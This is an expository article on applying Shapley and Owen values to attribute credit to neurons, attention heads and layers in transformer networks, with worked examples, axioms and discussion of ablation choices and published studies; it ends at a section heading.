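# Owen values and hierarchical Shapley attribution for neurons, attention heads and layers

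## A neural network as a cooperative game

The Shapley value divides a joint result among the participants who produced it. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in the early 1950s for cooperative games, in which players can form any team and every team earns a known amount. Machine-learning researchers later used it to explain models, mostly by treating a model's inputs, such as the columns of a table, as the players. The parts inside a network can also be the players. One switches them off in every combination, records how well the network still performs, and gives each part a share of the performance by the same rule. The Owen value, a later variant by Guillermo Owen, suits players who come in groups. It divides the result among the groups first and then among the members of each group. Most published work with Owen values concerns input features. Internal components are an obvious further use,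 since a network's parts already sit inside larger parts, but the credit a part receives then depends on how one draws the groups.

### The parts of a transformer

A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, cuts a text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) describe this computation in terms of a "residual stream", the running sum of a token's original vector and everything earlier layers have added to it. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between token positions, followed by a feed-forward part (the multi-layer perceptron, or MLP block), which works on each position separately. Both parts read from the stream and add their output to it.

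The attention part consists of several attention heads running in parallel. Programmers usually write a layer's heads as one large matrix multiplication, but Elhage and colleagues show that this is equivalent to running each head separately and adding up the results. Deleting one head's term from the sum therefore leaves the other heads in its layer unchanged, though it may change what later layers compute, because they read the altered sum.

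GPT-2 small, a 2019 model on which researchers still test many of these methods, illustrates the sizes involved. Its stream has 768 dimensions, and each layer has 12 heads of 64 dimensions, according to *An introduction to graphical tensor notation for mechanistic interpretability* (2024). Its 12 layers therefore have 144 heads in total. An MLP block typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, or 3,072 in this model. Neurons are nested in MLP blocks, dimensions in heads, and both heads and MLP blocks in layers. A component is any neuron, head, MLP block or layer that one can switch off by itself.

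### Four choices that fix the game

A cooperative game consists of a set N of n players and a value function v. Here, each player is a component of the network, or a group of components treated as one. A coalition S is the set of players left switched on in one run of the network, and v(S) is the network's score in that run. *Neuron Shapley* (2020) set up trained networks this way, with neurons as players. *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues, 2025) did the same with the neurons of a small digit classifier in one experiment and the 256 expert sub-networks of the language model Mixtral 8x7B in another. The network is not retrained between coalitions. By contrast, some games over input features, such as the feature-selection game in *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (Rozemberczki, Watson and colleagues, 2022), require a newly trained model for each coalition.

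The analyst has to choose which parts of the network are the players, how to switch them off, what to score and which inputs to average over, and changing any of these choices defines a different game.

Players can be smaller than a head. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026), for example, divides a single head's importance among three players, its query, key and value channels. The choice of units can affect whether a model's components look general-purpose or task-specific. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) compared two kinds of unit in the same five language models, though it did not calculate Shapley values. Each model had between 234 and 1,188 heads and MLP blocks, and between 229,376 and 350,208 MLP neurons. For each example of a task, the study selected the top-scoring tenth of the units, then identified those that recurred in at least half of the examples. With one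 of its two scoring methods, recurring heads and MLP blocks made up a median 88.6% of an example's selection, and recurring neurons only 3.9%. However, ablating a task's own heads and MLP blocks lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 points more than ablating those of another task, whereas for neurons the gap was 29.4 points.

Ablating a component, or switching it off, means replacing its output. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) gives the usual definitions. Zero ablation uses zeros, mean ablation uses the component's average output over the task's inputs, resample ablation uses its output on another input drawn at random, and counterfactual ablation uses its output on a matched prompt, such as the same sentence with different names. Li and Janson point out that any replacement can do damage in two ways. It deletes what the component had computed about the input,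 which is the effect one wants to measure, but it can also insert false information, so that the network treats the input as a different one or ends up in a state that never occurred in training. To estimate the second effect, they searched for the constant replacement that did the least harm. For the median head or MLP block of GPT-2 small, on a task of completing a sentence with the right name, that constant caused 11.1% of the loss from zero ablation, 33.0% of the loss from mean ablation and 17.7% of the loss from resample ablation, so most of the loss measured by these standard methods there did not come from deletion. The choice of method also changes how components rank by importance. The rank correlation with counterfactual ablation was 0.590 for zero ablation, 0.825 for mean ablation and 0.828 for resample ablation.

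*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) describes the same problem by placing every replacement value for a component on one scale. On a true-or-false task, +1 is the component's own output, 0 is an output with the true-or-false signal removed, and −1 is the component's output on the opposite statement. The positions of zero and mean ablation on this scale vary from prompt to prompt, so turning a component "off" does not change its signal by a fixed amount.

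By contrast, Li and Subramani repeated their experiments with mean ablation in place of zero ablation and found that the accuracy losses under the two methods were almost perfectly correlated (0.97) for heads and MLP blocks. The two findings are compatible because Li and Subramani removed whole sets of components and counted correct answers, whereas Li and Janson removed one component at a time and measured a much finer loss. A Shapley calculation uses coalitions of every size, and neither result shows how much the choice of ablation would change the Shapley values, so it seems wise to calculate them under two kinds of ablation and compare. Resampling also requires a choice of whether all the switched-off players take their outputs from the same other input or each from its own.

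The score may be accuracy, loss, or the difference between the network's outputs for the right answer and a particular wrong one. In Dixit and colleagues' digit classifiers, some neurons in the networks trained without regularisation had negative values for certain digits and positive values for others, so scoring the game on all ten digits together combines their helpful and harmful effects. The choice of inputs also mattered in Mixtral, where arithmetic relied heavily on experts in the middle layers, while recalling capital cities relied on the first and last layers and hardly on the middle.

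No rule for sharing credit can repair a bad choice of coalition scores. *Beyond Shapley Values* (Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and Charpentier, 2025) argues, for input features, that the axioms people cite in favour of the Shapley value govern how to summarise the coalition scores but not which scores to collect. The argument does not depend on what the players are, so it also applies to heads and neurons.

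### The Shapley value

All players begin switched off and are then switched on one at a time, in some order. A player's added value is the change in the score when it is switched on. The Shapley value φ(i) of player i is its average added value over all n! orders.

Many orders repeat the same comparison, since what i adds depends only on which players are already on and not on the sequence in which they arrived. Suppose the players in S come before i. They can arrive in |S|! sequences, and the players after i in (n − |S| − 1)! sequences. Counting these gives the formula by coalitions, where the sum runs over all sets S that do not contain i:

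φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Shapley proved that this is the only rule with four properties, which Rozemberczki and colleagues list as follows (the wording here is for networks).

- Efficiency: the players' values add up to v(N) − v(∅), the score of the full network minus the score with every player off. In any single order the gains add up to exactly this difference, so their averages do too. Many textbooks set v(∅) to zero, but a network with every player off still produces an output and will sometimes be right by luck.
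- Symmetry: two players that add the same amount to every coalition containing neither of them receive the same value.
- Null player: a player that adds nothing to any coalition receives zero.
- Additivity: if the score is the sum of two scores, each player's value is the sum of its values in the two separate games.

If the score is an average over inputs, additivity lets one calculate the values for each input and then average them. Some texts, including the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' entry *Shapley value*, give only three axioms. The entry's efficiency axiom applies to any set of players that accounts for the whole game by itself, which already forces every player outside the set to receive zero.

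Researchers disagree about how much the axioms should matter in explaining a model. Il Idrissi and colleagues would require only efficiency. They note that the values still add up to the right total if the average over orders uses any other set of probabilities instead of treating all orders as equally likely. The Owen value is one of these averages, because it includes only some of the orders.

### Three heads, two of them duplicates

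A small example is enough to show what the Shapley value does with spare parts. Take three heads, A1, A2 and B. The score is 1 if B is on together with at least one of A1 and A2, and 0 otherwise. One can picture A1 and A2 as duplicates that each fetch the same name from earlier in a sentence, and B as a head that turns the name into an answer. The eight coalitions score as follows:

| Players left on | Score v(S) |
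|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| A1 | 0 |
| A2 | 0 |
| B | 0 |
| A1, A2 | 0 |
| A1, B | 1 |
| A2, B | 1 |
| A1, A2, B | 1 |

In every order, the score rises from 0 to 1 exactly once, and the head switched on at that step receives credit for the whole gain.

| Order of switching on | A1 adds | A2 adds | B adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1, A2, B | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A1, B, A2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A2, A1, B | 0 | 0 | 1 |
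| A2, B, A1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B, A1, A2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B, A2, A1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 |

The coalition formula gives the same result. A1 adds something only to the coalition {B}, which has weight 1! × 1! / 3! = 1/6.

The most common test of a component is simpler. It ablates that component alone in the full network and measures how much the score drops. Removing either A1 or A2 alone leaves the score at 1, but removing both brings it to 0. The two heads are redundant, so a test that removes one component at a time gives A1 the same result as a head that does nothing. The Shapley value distinguishes A1 from such a head because it also counts A1's contribution when B is on and A2 is off.

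In real networks, removing components together can do more damage than the sum of their individual effects. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, studied GPT-2 small on sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary". Three "name-mover" heads play a large part in writing the name to the output, and earlier research had identified eight backups. In the intact network, the right name led by a margin of 2.57. Removing the three main heads together reduced this margin by only 0.28, and removing the eight backups reduced it by 0.30. Removing all eleven reduced it by 1.30, about twice the 0.67 total from removing each head alone. *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (2026) reports a starker case from a network trained to sort, where ablating certain components one at a time reduced accuracy by 3.1% each on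 average, and ablating them together reduced it by 43.8%. The 3.1% is an average, so how far the joint loss exceeds the sum of the single losses depends on how many components were ablated.

The backups in GPT-2 small are not quite duplicates like A1 and A2. They contribute rather little until the main heads are removed, and then their direct contribution to the margin roughly triples, from 0.57 to 1.68. Ahmad and colleagues doubt that ablation switches anything on. They argue that the compensating parts already oppose the main signal in the intact network, and that ablation only removes this opposition. Seven of the ten heads they could test in this circuit fitted that pattern. The Shapley value is the same under either explanation because it depends only on the coalition scores.

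A value of 1/6 could belong to a redundant head or to one that makes a small contribution by itself. Dixit and colleagues warn that one cannot infer redundancy from individual contributions. Identifying it requires knowing which sets of players produce the score together.

### Dividends

The dividend of a set of players, also called the Harsanyi dividend, is the part of the score that its members produce jointly and none of its smaller subsets produces. One finds it by working upwards: take the score of the set and subtract the dividends of all its smaller subsets. Written out in one step, with the sum running over all subsets T of S, including S itself,

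d(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) × v(T)

*Top-$k$ Retrieval Leaves Memory Value Undetermined* (2026) states the converse, that v(S) is the sum of the dividends of all subsets of S, and that the dividends are the only numbers with this property.

In the three-head example, the empty set and the single heads have dividend 0, and so does {A1, A2}, because the two A heads score 0 without B. The pair {A1, B} scores 1 and its smaller subsets all have dividend 0, so its dividend is 1. The same goes for {A2, B}. All three heads together also score 1, and subtracting the dividends of the two pairs gives a dividend of 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. This corrects a double count, since either pair is enough to score 1 but the full set still scores only 1.

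The Shapley value splits each set's dividend equally among its members. A1 receives half of the dividend of {A1, B} and a third of the three-member set's dividend of −1, for a total of 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6. B receives half of each pair's dividend and a third of the −1, for a total of 1/2 + 1/2 − 1/3 = 2/3. These values match the averages from the table of orders.

Ablation papers often work in the other direction, starting from the full network and measuring how much performance drops after each removal. Gong and colleagues define their interaction terms this way, using the same alternating sum. For the three heads, the non-zero terms are then 1 for {B}, 1 for {A1, A2} and −1 for all three. The pair's term is positive because the A heads are redundant, so removing both lowers performance more than the two single removals combined. Sharing each term equally among its heads again gives 1/6, 1/6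 and 2/3, but the sign of an interaction is hard to interpret without knowing which direction was used.

### Two participants or one

The two A heads together receive 1/3 of the credit and B receives 2/3, although the score is 0 if B is off and also 0 if both A heads are off. B receives more because it gets the gain whenever at least one A head is already on, which happens in four of the six orders. With ten duplicates instead of two, B would receive 10/11, even though the network would behave the same way. This will seem odd to someone who regards A1 and A2 as one function that training happened to store twice, and who would want the pair and B to receive equal credit, but someone who wants to know what each physical head adds may see no problem with it. We can't tell from the eight scores whether duplicate heads should count as two participants or one.

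## How the Owen value splits credit between groups and within them

Guillermo Owen introduced the Owen value in 1977, in *Values of games with a priori unions*. The analyst decides whether A1 and A2 count as two participants or one by sorting the players into groups before calculating anything. Every player must belong to exactly one group, and a group may have a single member. The first stage of the calculation treats each group as a single player, which joins whole or not at all, and gives it its Shapley value in the game between groups. The second stage divides that value among the group's members by applying the Shapley value again inside the group.

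### Orders that keep each group together

The shortest definition combines both stages. It uses only those of the n! possible player orders in which the members of each group join consecutively. A player's Owen value is the average value it adds when it joins, taken over these orders. Wiese (2010), in *Applied cooperative game theory*, calculates the number of such orders as k! multiplied by g! for every group, because k groups can be arranged in k! ways and the members of a group of size g in g! ways. Grouping the 144 heads of GPT-2 small by layer leaves about 10^113 of the roughly 10^250 possible orders.

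If A1 and A2 form one group and B is alone in another, four of the six orders of the three heads remain. The other two, (A1, B, A2) and (A2, B, A1), are excluded because B separates the duplicates.

| Order, with groups {A1, A2} and {B} | A1 adds | A2 adds | B adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1, A2, B | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A2, A1, B | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B, A1, A2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B, A2, A1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

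B's share falls from 2/3 to 1/2 because B received the credit in both of the excluded orders. The pair and B now split the credit equally, as someone who thinks of A1 and A2 as one function stored twice would want. Wiese describes the same game with gloves, where two people each own a left glove, a third owns a right glove, and only a matching pair is worth anything. Grouping the left-glove owners then represents a cartel, which raises their combined share from 1/3 to 1/2.

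Now put A1 and B together and leave A2 alone.

| Order, with groups {A1, B} and {A2} | A1 adds | A2 adds | B adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1, B, A2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B, A1, A2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A2, A1, B | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A2, B, A1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 1/4 | 0 | 3/4 |

The network and all eight of its scores are the same as before, but A2 now receives nothing and its exact duplicate, A1, receives 1/4. A2 can change the score only if it is switched on after B and before A1, and the grouping rules out that order.

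### The formula

Many permitted orders repeat the same comparison, and counting the repeats gives a formula, as it does for the Shapley value. Suppose there are m groups, and player i belongs to a group G with g members. Let R be any set of groups other than G, let Q be all the players in those groups, and let S be any set of members of G that leaves out i. Then

Ow(i) = Σ_R Σ_S [ |R|! (m − |R| − 1)! / m! ] × [ |S|! (g − |S| − 1)! / g! ] × [ v(Q ∪ S ∪ {i}) − v(Q ∪ S) ]

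The two sums run over all R and all S, each including the empty set. The first weight is the probability that exactly the groups in R come before G when the groups arrive in random order. The second is the probability that exactly the members in S come before i when the members of G arrive in random order. The last bracket is what i adds when the groups in R are fully on, the members in S are on, and all other players are off.

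With groups {A1, A2} and {B}, head A1 adds something only when R contains the group {B} and S is empty. The weight for R is 1! × 0! / 2! = 1/2, the weight for S is 0! × 1! / 2! = 1/2, and their product is 1/4, as in the table.

Every coalition in the formula consists of some whole groups plus, at most, part of one more. So if the groups are layers, the network's score with half the heads of layer 3 and half the heads of layer 7 switched on has no effect on any head's Owen value. *Highly mutually dependent unions and new axiomatizations of the Owen value* (He, Shan and Zhou, 2025) turns this into an axiom, which requires that a player receive the same amount in two games if the value it adds to each coalition in the formula is the same in both. Whether to ignore the other coalitions depends on the purpose, since they are the ones that would show how particular heads in one layer work with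 particular heads in another while both layers are incomplete.

### The two stages, step by step

The first stage is an ordinary Shapley calculation with groups as players. The second stage requires a score for every subset of a group, and it isn't obvious how to define that score. Testing a few heads of a layer with the rest of the network off would miss their interactions with other layers.

Owen's solution is to let each subset S of a group G stand in for G in the game between groups. The rest of G stays off, and every other group takes part as a whole. The Shapley value of S in that game is its score w(S) in a new game among the members of G, called the internal game. Player i's Owen value is its Shapley value in the internal game. Game theorists think of w(S) as a bargaining position, since it is what S would earn in the group's place if its partners left. *The Shapley-Solidarity Value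 for Games with a Coalition Structure* (Calvo and Gutiérrez, 2013) sets out this construction in detail.

For the groups {A1, B} and {A2}, the internal game of {A1, B} has these scores:

- w({A1}) = 0, because A1 and A2 achieve nothing without B.
- w({B}) = 1/2, because B and A2 need each other to score 1 and so share it equally.
- w({A1, B}) = 1, because A1 and B score 1 whether or not A2 is on.

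If A1 comes first inside the group, it adds 0 and B then adds 1. If B comes first, it adds 1/2 and A1 then adds the other 1/2. The averages are 1/4 for A1 and 3/4 for B. B gets more because A2 can replace A1 but nothing can replace B. In a network without A2, A1 and B would receive 1/2 each, so A2 greatly affects how they divide the credit even though it receives none.

The equivalence with the formula follows from the definition of w(S), which is the average of v(Q ∪ S) − v(Q) over all orders of the groups, where Q contains the players of the groups that come before G. When i joins S, w changes by w(S ∪ {i}) − w(S). The v(Q) terms cancel in this difference, which leaves the average of v(Q ∪ S ∪ {i}) − v(Q ∪ S). Averaging again over the possible sets S of members of G that come before i gives the double sum.

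*The axiomatic approach to three values in games with coalition structure* (Gómez-Rúa and Vidal-Puga, 2008) describes the Owen value as the Shapley value applied twice. Other values keep the two stages but change the sharing rule in one of them.

### What a group receives in total

The Owen values of a group's members add up to the group's Shapley value in the game between groups. In every permitted order, the group's members are switched on consecutively, so their gains add up to the gain from switching on the whole group at once. Every sequence of the groups appears equally often among the permitted orders, so averaging this total over them gives the group's Shapley value.

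Ordinary Shapley values lack this property. A1 and A2 receive 1/6 each, or 1/3 together, but the pair receives 1/2 when treated as a single player. If an analyst calculates Shapley values separately for layers and for heads, the credits of a layer's heads could easily fail to add up to the layer's credit.

Sussek and Heindorf (2026) ran into this problem with input features in *Explaining Temporal Graph Predictions With Shapley Values*. Their models predict links in a graph from a sequence of timed events, each with several features. They wanted one score for each event and a breakdown of that score by feature. Shapley values for the individual features do not in general add up to the event's own value, so they made each event a group and used Owen values, which do add up to it. Their results concern inputs only, but Owen values add up this way whatever the players are, including heads within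 layers or neurons within MLP blocks, provided that both levels use the same groups and the same kind of ablation.

The Owen value equals the Shapley value if each player, such as an attention head, is its own group, or if all the players form one group. No order can break up a group of one, and a group that includes every player has no outsiders to come between its members, so all n! orders are permitted in both cases.

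There is a less obvious connection as well. Wiese reports a theorem of André Casajus that if one draws the grouping at random, in a way that does not depend on which player is which, the expected Owen value is the Shapley value. The three heads can be split into a pair and a single head in three ways:

| Groups | A1 | A2 | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| {A1, A2}, {B} | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| {A1, B}, {A2} | 1/4 | 0 | 3/4 |
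| {A2, B}, {A1} | 0 | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| Average | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 |

The last row is the Shapley value. Arguably, it suits an analyst who has no idea which heads belong together, while using the Owen value means making a definite claim about how they are grouped.

### Owen's axioms

Owen derived his value from five axioms, which Khmelnitskaya and Yanovskaya (2005), in *Owen coalitional value without additivity axiom*, restate. Efficiency, additivity and the null-player axiom carry over from the Shapley value: additivity now compares games with the same groups, and a null player receives zero whatever group it is in. Two new axioms replace Shapley's symmetry axiom, which covers any two players:

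- Symmetry within groups: two members of the same group that add the same amount to every coalition containing neither of them receive the same value.
- Symmetry between groups: two groups that add the same amount to every set of other groups receive the same total.

Symmetry between groups distinguishes the Owen value from the Shapley value, which satisfies the other four axioms whatever the groups are. The Shapley value fails this one in the three-head example, where {A1, A2} and {B} each contribute nothing without the other, yet it gives {A1, A2} 1/3 and {B} 2/3.

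For the grouping {A1, A2}, {B}, Wiese derives the values from the axioms without listing any orders. The two groups are symmetric, so they receive equal totals, and by efficiency each total is 1/2. A1 and A2 are symmetric within their group, so each receives 1/4.

This shortcut doesn't work for {A1, B} and {A2}, where neither the groups nor the members of the pair are symmetric. The general method uses dividends. One splits the game into separate pieces, one for each set T with a non-zero dividend d(T). A piece scores d(T) if all of T is on and 0 otherwise. In such a piece, players outside T are null and receive zero. All groups with a member in T are symmetric, so they share d(T) equally, and inside each of these groups the members that belong to T share equally too. Additivity then puts the pieces back together. The result is a third formula for the Owen value, where the sum runs over all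 sets T that contain i:

Ow(i) = Σ d(T) / (m_T × g_T)

Here m_T is the number of groups with at least one member in T, and g_T is the number of members of i's own group in T. The Shapley value instead divides each d(T) by the size of T.

The three-head game has dividends of 1 for {A1, B}, 1 for {A2, B} and −1 for all three heads. Under the grouping {A1, B}, {A2}, head A2 receives half of the dividend of {A2, B} for being able to work with B. It also receives half of the −1 for duplicating what the other group can already do. Its share is half because the three heads belong to two groups and A2 is the only member of its own. The two shares happen to cancel, so A2's total is 1/2 − 1/2 = 0.

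### Other sets of axioms

Khmelnitskaya and Yanovskaya object that additivity is a mathematical convenience with no bearing on fairness. They replace additivity and the null-player axiom with marginality, which requires that a player's value depend only on what that player adds to each coalition. The Owen value is again the only value that satisfies marginality, efficiency and the two symmetry axioms. In *Second-Order Productivity, Second-Order Payoffs, and the Owen Value*, Casajus and Takeng (2021) look at how one player's presence changes what another player adds. This is natural to measure for redundant components such as A1 and A2, since with B on, switching on A1 first reduces what A2 adds from 1 to 0.

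Calvo and Gutiérrez describe another approach, based on what players would lose if others left the game. The Owen value is the only efficient value that balances these losses both between groups and between members of the same group. In the group {A1, B}, A1 would lose its whole 1/4 if B left, and B would also lose 1/4 if A1 left, falling from 3/4 to 1/2.

He and colleagues replace symmetry between groups with a weaker condition, which requires equal totals only for groups that are "highly mutually dependent". Two groups are highly mutually dependent if, for any pair of players with one from each group, neither adds anything to a coalition that lacks the other. {A1, A2} and {B} don't meet this definition because A1 and A2 are redundant. The groups need each other as wholes, but B can do without A1 as long as A2 is on. To cover such cases, He and colleagues add an axiom that carries values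 over from one game to another. In a simpler game where all three heads are necessary, the two groups are highly mutually dependent, so B receives 1/2. By the added axiom, B must receive the same in the original three-head game. The final values are still Owen's, but they rest on different assumptions, and someone who doubts that redundant and non-redundant groups deserve the same total can see which axiom to reject.

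### Identical heads with different credit

Swapping A1 and A2 in any coalition leaves the score unchanged. But when the groups are {A1, B} and {A2}, the Owen value gives 1/4 to A1 and 0 to A2.

A2 is not a null player, because it raises the score from 0 to 1 when it joins B alone. Removing it would also change the other heads' Owen values, A1's from 1/4 to 1/2 and B's from 3/4 to 1/2. Removing a null player leaves every other player's Owen value unchanged, a property that He and colleagues call "null player out". An Owen value of zero therefore does not show that a component does nothing.

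The usual defence is that the groups are part of the question. Calvo and Gutiérrez stress that Owen's approach takes the groups as given and does not try to determine which groups should form. Suppose a researcher has identified A1 and B as a circuit and wants to know what the rest of the network adds to it. When the whole circuit is on, the score is already 1, and when it is off, A2 cannot raise the score without B. A2 adds nothing in either case, so zero is the right answer to the researcher's question.

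Economists have accepted similar results. Casajus (2006), in *An efficient value for TU games with a cooperation structure*, considers three productive players, any two of whom can earn 1. Without groups, each receives 1/3. If two form a bloc, they receive 1/2 each and the third receives nothing, although all three are equally productive. Casajus finds this intuitive because the bloc can already earn everything and bargains as one person. Belau (2015), in *A Note on the Owen Value for Glove Games*, considers it an advantage of the Owen value that, unlike the Shapley value, it accounts for the difference between productive and unproductive traders.

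These arguments are less persuasive for a neural network. Casajus's two players have a reason to form a bloc, since it raises their share. The third player gets less because the others made a deal, but attention heads don't make deals. Hart and Kurz (1983), in *Endogenous Formation of Coalitions*, use each player's value within a given grouping to study which groupings would be stable if players could choose, but this has no obvious meaning for components that cannot choose. The analyst chooses the groups, and the eight scores give no reason to pair B with A1 rather than A2. Pairing B with A2 would swap the credit given to A1 and A2. Reporting that "A2 contributes nothing" without naming the groups therefore presents the analyst's choice as a fact about the network.

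Both sides are right, but about different uses. The zero is correct for a question about a circuit and the rest of the network, but it is a poor guide to what A2 can do. To study the circuit, the researcher needs a reason for the grouping that does not come from the scores, such as where the heads are or which of them read each other's output. To study what A2 can do, the researcher should at least put A1 and A2 in the same group, because symmetry within groups then guarantees them equal credit. That is not always possible if the groups are layers, because two heads that do the same job may well be in different layers.

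## When grouping changes a component's share

The Shapley value and the Owen value differ only in how they split each dividend. Of the dividend of a set T with t members, player i receives 1/t under the Shapley value and 1/(m_T × g_T) under the Owen value, where T touches m_T groups (has members in them) and has g_T members in i's own group. The difference between player i's two values, summed over all sets T that contain i, is then

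Ow(i) − φ(i) = Σ d(T) × [ 1 / (m_T × g_T) − 1 / t ]

A choice of groups can therefore change a component's credit only through sets for which the dividend and the bracket are both non-zero.

### Which interactions move credit

T has an average of t/m_T members in each group it touches. The Owen share is the Shapley share, 1/t, multiplied by this average and divided by g_T. Grouping therefore raises a component's share of the dividend if its group contains fewer members of T than average, and lowers it if its group contains more.

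Grouping changes how credit is divided only for interactions among three or more components that are spread unevenly over the groups. A single component keeps its own dividend, and the members of a pair get half each whether they are in the same group (1 × 2) or in different groups (2 × 1). The division also stays the same for a set that lies inside one group, or for a set with equally many members in every group it touches, such as four heads spread two and two over two layers.

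| Size of T | Members in each group | Shapley share of each member | Owen shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | any | 1/2 | 1/2 each |
| 3 | 2 and 1 | 1/3 | 1/4 each for the two, 1/2 for the one |
| 4 | 2 and 2 | 1/4 | 1/4 each |
| 4 | 3 and 1 | 1/4 | 1/6 each for the three, 1/2 for the one |
| 4 | 2, 1 and 1 | 1/4 | 1/6 each for the two, 1/3 for each of the others |

Suppose the groups are the layers of GPT-2 small, and 11 heads of one layer interact with a single head of another. The Owen value gives the single head 1/2 of the dividend and the others 1/22 each, while the Shapley value gives all twelve 1/12. Of the possible sets of three heads, 21% are uneven, as are 39% of the possible sets of four. How much credit grouping moves depends on the dividends of those sets, which have to be measured.

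Besner (2018), in *Two classes of weighted values for coalition structures*, describes how to split a dividend when groups are nested inside larger groups at any number of levels. The extended Owen value for this case, known as the Winter value, divides the dividend equally once at each level. Pairwise interactions are still split equally, because two players end up in different subgroups at exactly one level, and only the division at that level splits the dividend between them.

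Besner also proves that every player would receive its Shapley value if the dividend were split among groups in proportion to their number of members in T, instead of equally. The difference between the two values therefore comes entirely from counting each group once per interaction, however many of its members take part.

### Duplicates and synergies

In the three-head example, only the dividend of −1, which belongs to all three heads together, can move.

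| Set | Dividend | No groups | {A1, A2}, {B} | {A1, B}, {A2} |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {A1, B} | 1 | A1 1/2, B 1/2 | A1 1/2, B 1/2 | A1 1/2, B 1/2 |
| {A2, B} | 1 | A2 1/2, B 1/2 | A2 1/2, B 1/2 | A2 1/2, B 1/2 |
| {A1, A2, B} | −1 | −1/3 each | A1 −1/4, A2 −1/4, B −1/2 | A1 −1/4, A2 −1/2, B −1/4 |
| Total | 1 | A1 1/6, A2 1/6, B 2/3 | A1 1/4, A2 1/4, B 1/2 | A1 1/4, A2 0, B 3/4 |

The totals match the averages over orders. In both groupings, the head that is alone in its group is assigned half of the −1 instead of a third, so its share falls by 1/6, and the shares of the two grouped heads rise by 1/12 each.

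Now suppose the network scores 1 only if all three heads are on. The set of all three then has a dividend of 1, and every other set has a dividend of 0. The Shapley value gives each head 1/3. If we group any two heads, the Owen value gives them 1/4 each and the third head 1/2, so this time the lone head gains 1/6. A head gains from being alone in its group when the interaction is a synergy and loses when the interaction corrects for redundancy, so knowing the grouping isn't enough to predict whether the head's share will rise or fall.

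The two networks also show a drawback of grouping duplicates together. With the groups {A1, A2} and {B}, the Owen values are 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2 in both networks. Someone who saw only these values could not tell whether A1 and A2 are interchangeable or whether the network needs both. The Shapley values distinguish the two cases, giving each A head 1/6 in the first and 1/3 in the second.

### Approximations that stop at pairs

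Calculating only the dividends of single components and pairs can distort the values, though it saves computation because the number of sets doubles with every added component. In the three-head example, this approximation gives A1 and A2 1/2 each and B 1. These values total 2, although the network's score never exceeds 1. They are also the same for every grouping, because the approximation omits the only dividend whose division among the heads depends on the grouping.

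Bouchaffra (2026), in *A Game-Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher-Order Synergy in Attention Heads*, applies this truncation to GPT-2, the older text-encoding model BERT, and TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters. The results concern internal components, but the game does not involve switching heads off. For 500 examples from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school maths problems, Bouchaffra recorded which positions each head attended to most strongly. The value of a set of heads is the joint entropy of these records, a measure of how much they vary from example to example. The study derives this value from a theory in which each head is an agent that minimises a quantity called free energy. The importance score of head i is

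score(i) = H(i) + 1/2 × Σ I(i, j)

where H(i) is the entropy of the head's own record and I(i, j) is its mutual information with another head j in the same layer, or how much knowing one record reduces uncertainty about the other.

Regrouping the heads cannot change these scores. H(i) belongs to one head, and the Owen value splits each I(i, j) equally between its two heads, whatever the groups are. Replacing the Shapley weights with Owen weights therefore leaves every head's score and every group's total unchanged, whether the heads are grouped by layer, by function or at random. Because the formula rules out any effect in advance, the unchanged scores are not evidence that grouping does not matter in these models.

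The omitted terms can evidently be as large as the pairwise ones, even when they reflect redundancy. Bouchaffra argues that pairs are enough where higher-order interactions are weak or mostly redundant, and found that every set of three heads had a negative dividend. The dividend for heads 0, 1 and 2 in the first layer of GPT-2 was −5.403, while the dividends for pairs in that layer ranged from about 5.4 to 6.2. Each head in a layer of 12 belongs to 11 pairs but to 55 sets of three. If the other sets of three have similar dividends, those that include a given head would contribute about −99 to its Shapley value, compared with roughly 33 from the pairs.

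However, these numbers may reflect the sample size more than the heads. The entropy of 500 observations cannot exceed the natural logarithm of 500, which is 6.215, and it reaches this ceiling when every example produces a different record. Nearly all pairs in BERT's first layer have a mutual information of 6.215. Bouchaffra interprets this as high redundancy, but if two heads each produce a different record for every example, either record identifies the example and so determines the other. Their mutual information is then 6.215 even if the heads are unrelated. The same explanation fits the set of three heads in GPT-2. If heads 0 and 2 each identify the example and head 1 has an entropy of about 5.4, the formula gives a mutual information of 5.4 for pairs that include head 1 and a dividend of −5.4 for the three heads together.

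The published score also has a sign problem. If the value of a set is its joint entropy, the dividend of a pair is the joint entropy minus the two separate entropies, which is the negative of their mutual information. A consistent truncation would subtract the mutual information from H(i), but the published score adds it, so a head scores higher the more its record overlaps with those of other heads. For a layer of 12 heads all at the ceiling, the published formula gives each head about 40, while the exact Shapley value of the entropy game would be 6.215 / 12, or about 0.52.

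Bouchaffra tested the scores by removing the lowest-scoring heads from GPT-2. Removing the lowest-scoring 20% raised perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, from 28.4 to 33.4, while removing a random 20% raised it to about 38.0. When up to about 12% of the heads were removed, random choice sometimes did better. The result at 20% suggests that the ranking contains some useful information, but that information need not come from interactions. In a layer where any two heads together identify the example, I(i, j) equals H(i) + H(j) − 6.215, so the score ranks the heads exactly as their individual entropies do.

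### A group as one player and the sum of its members

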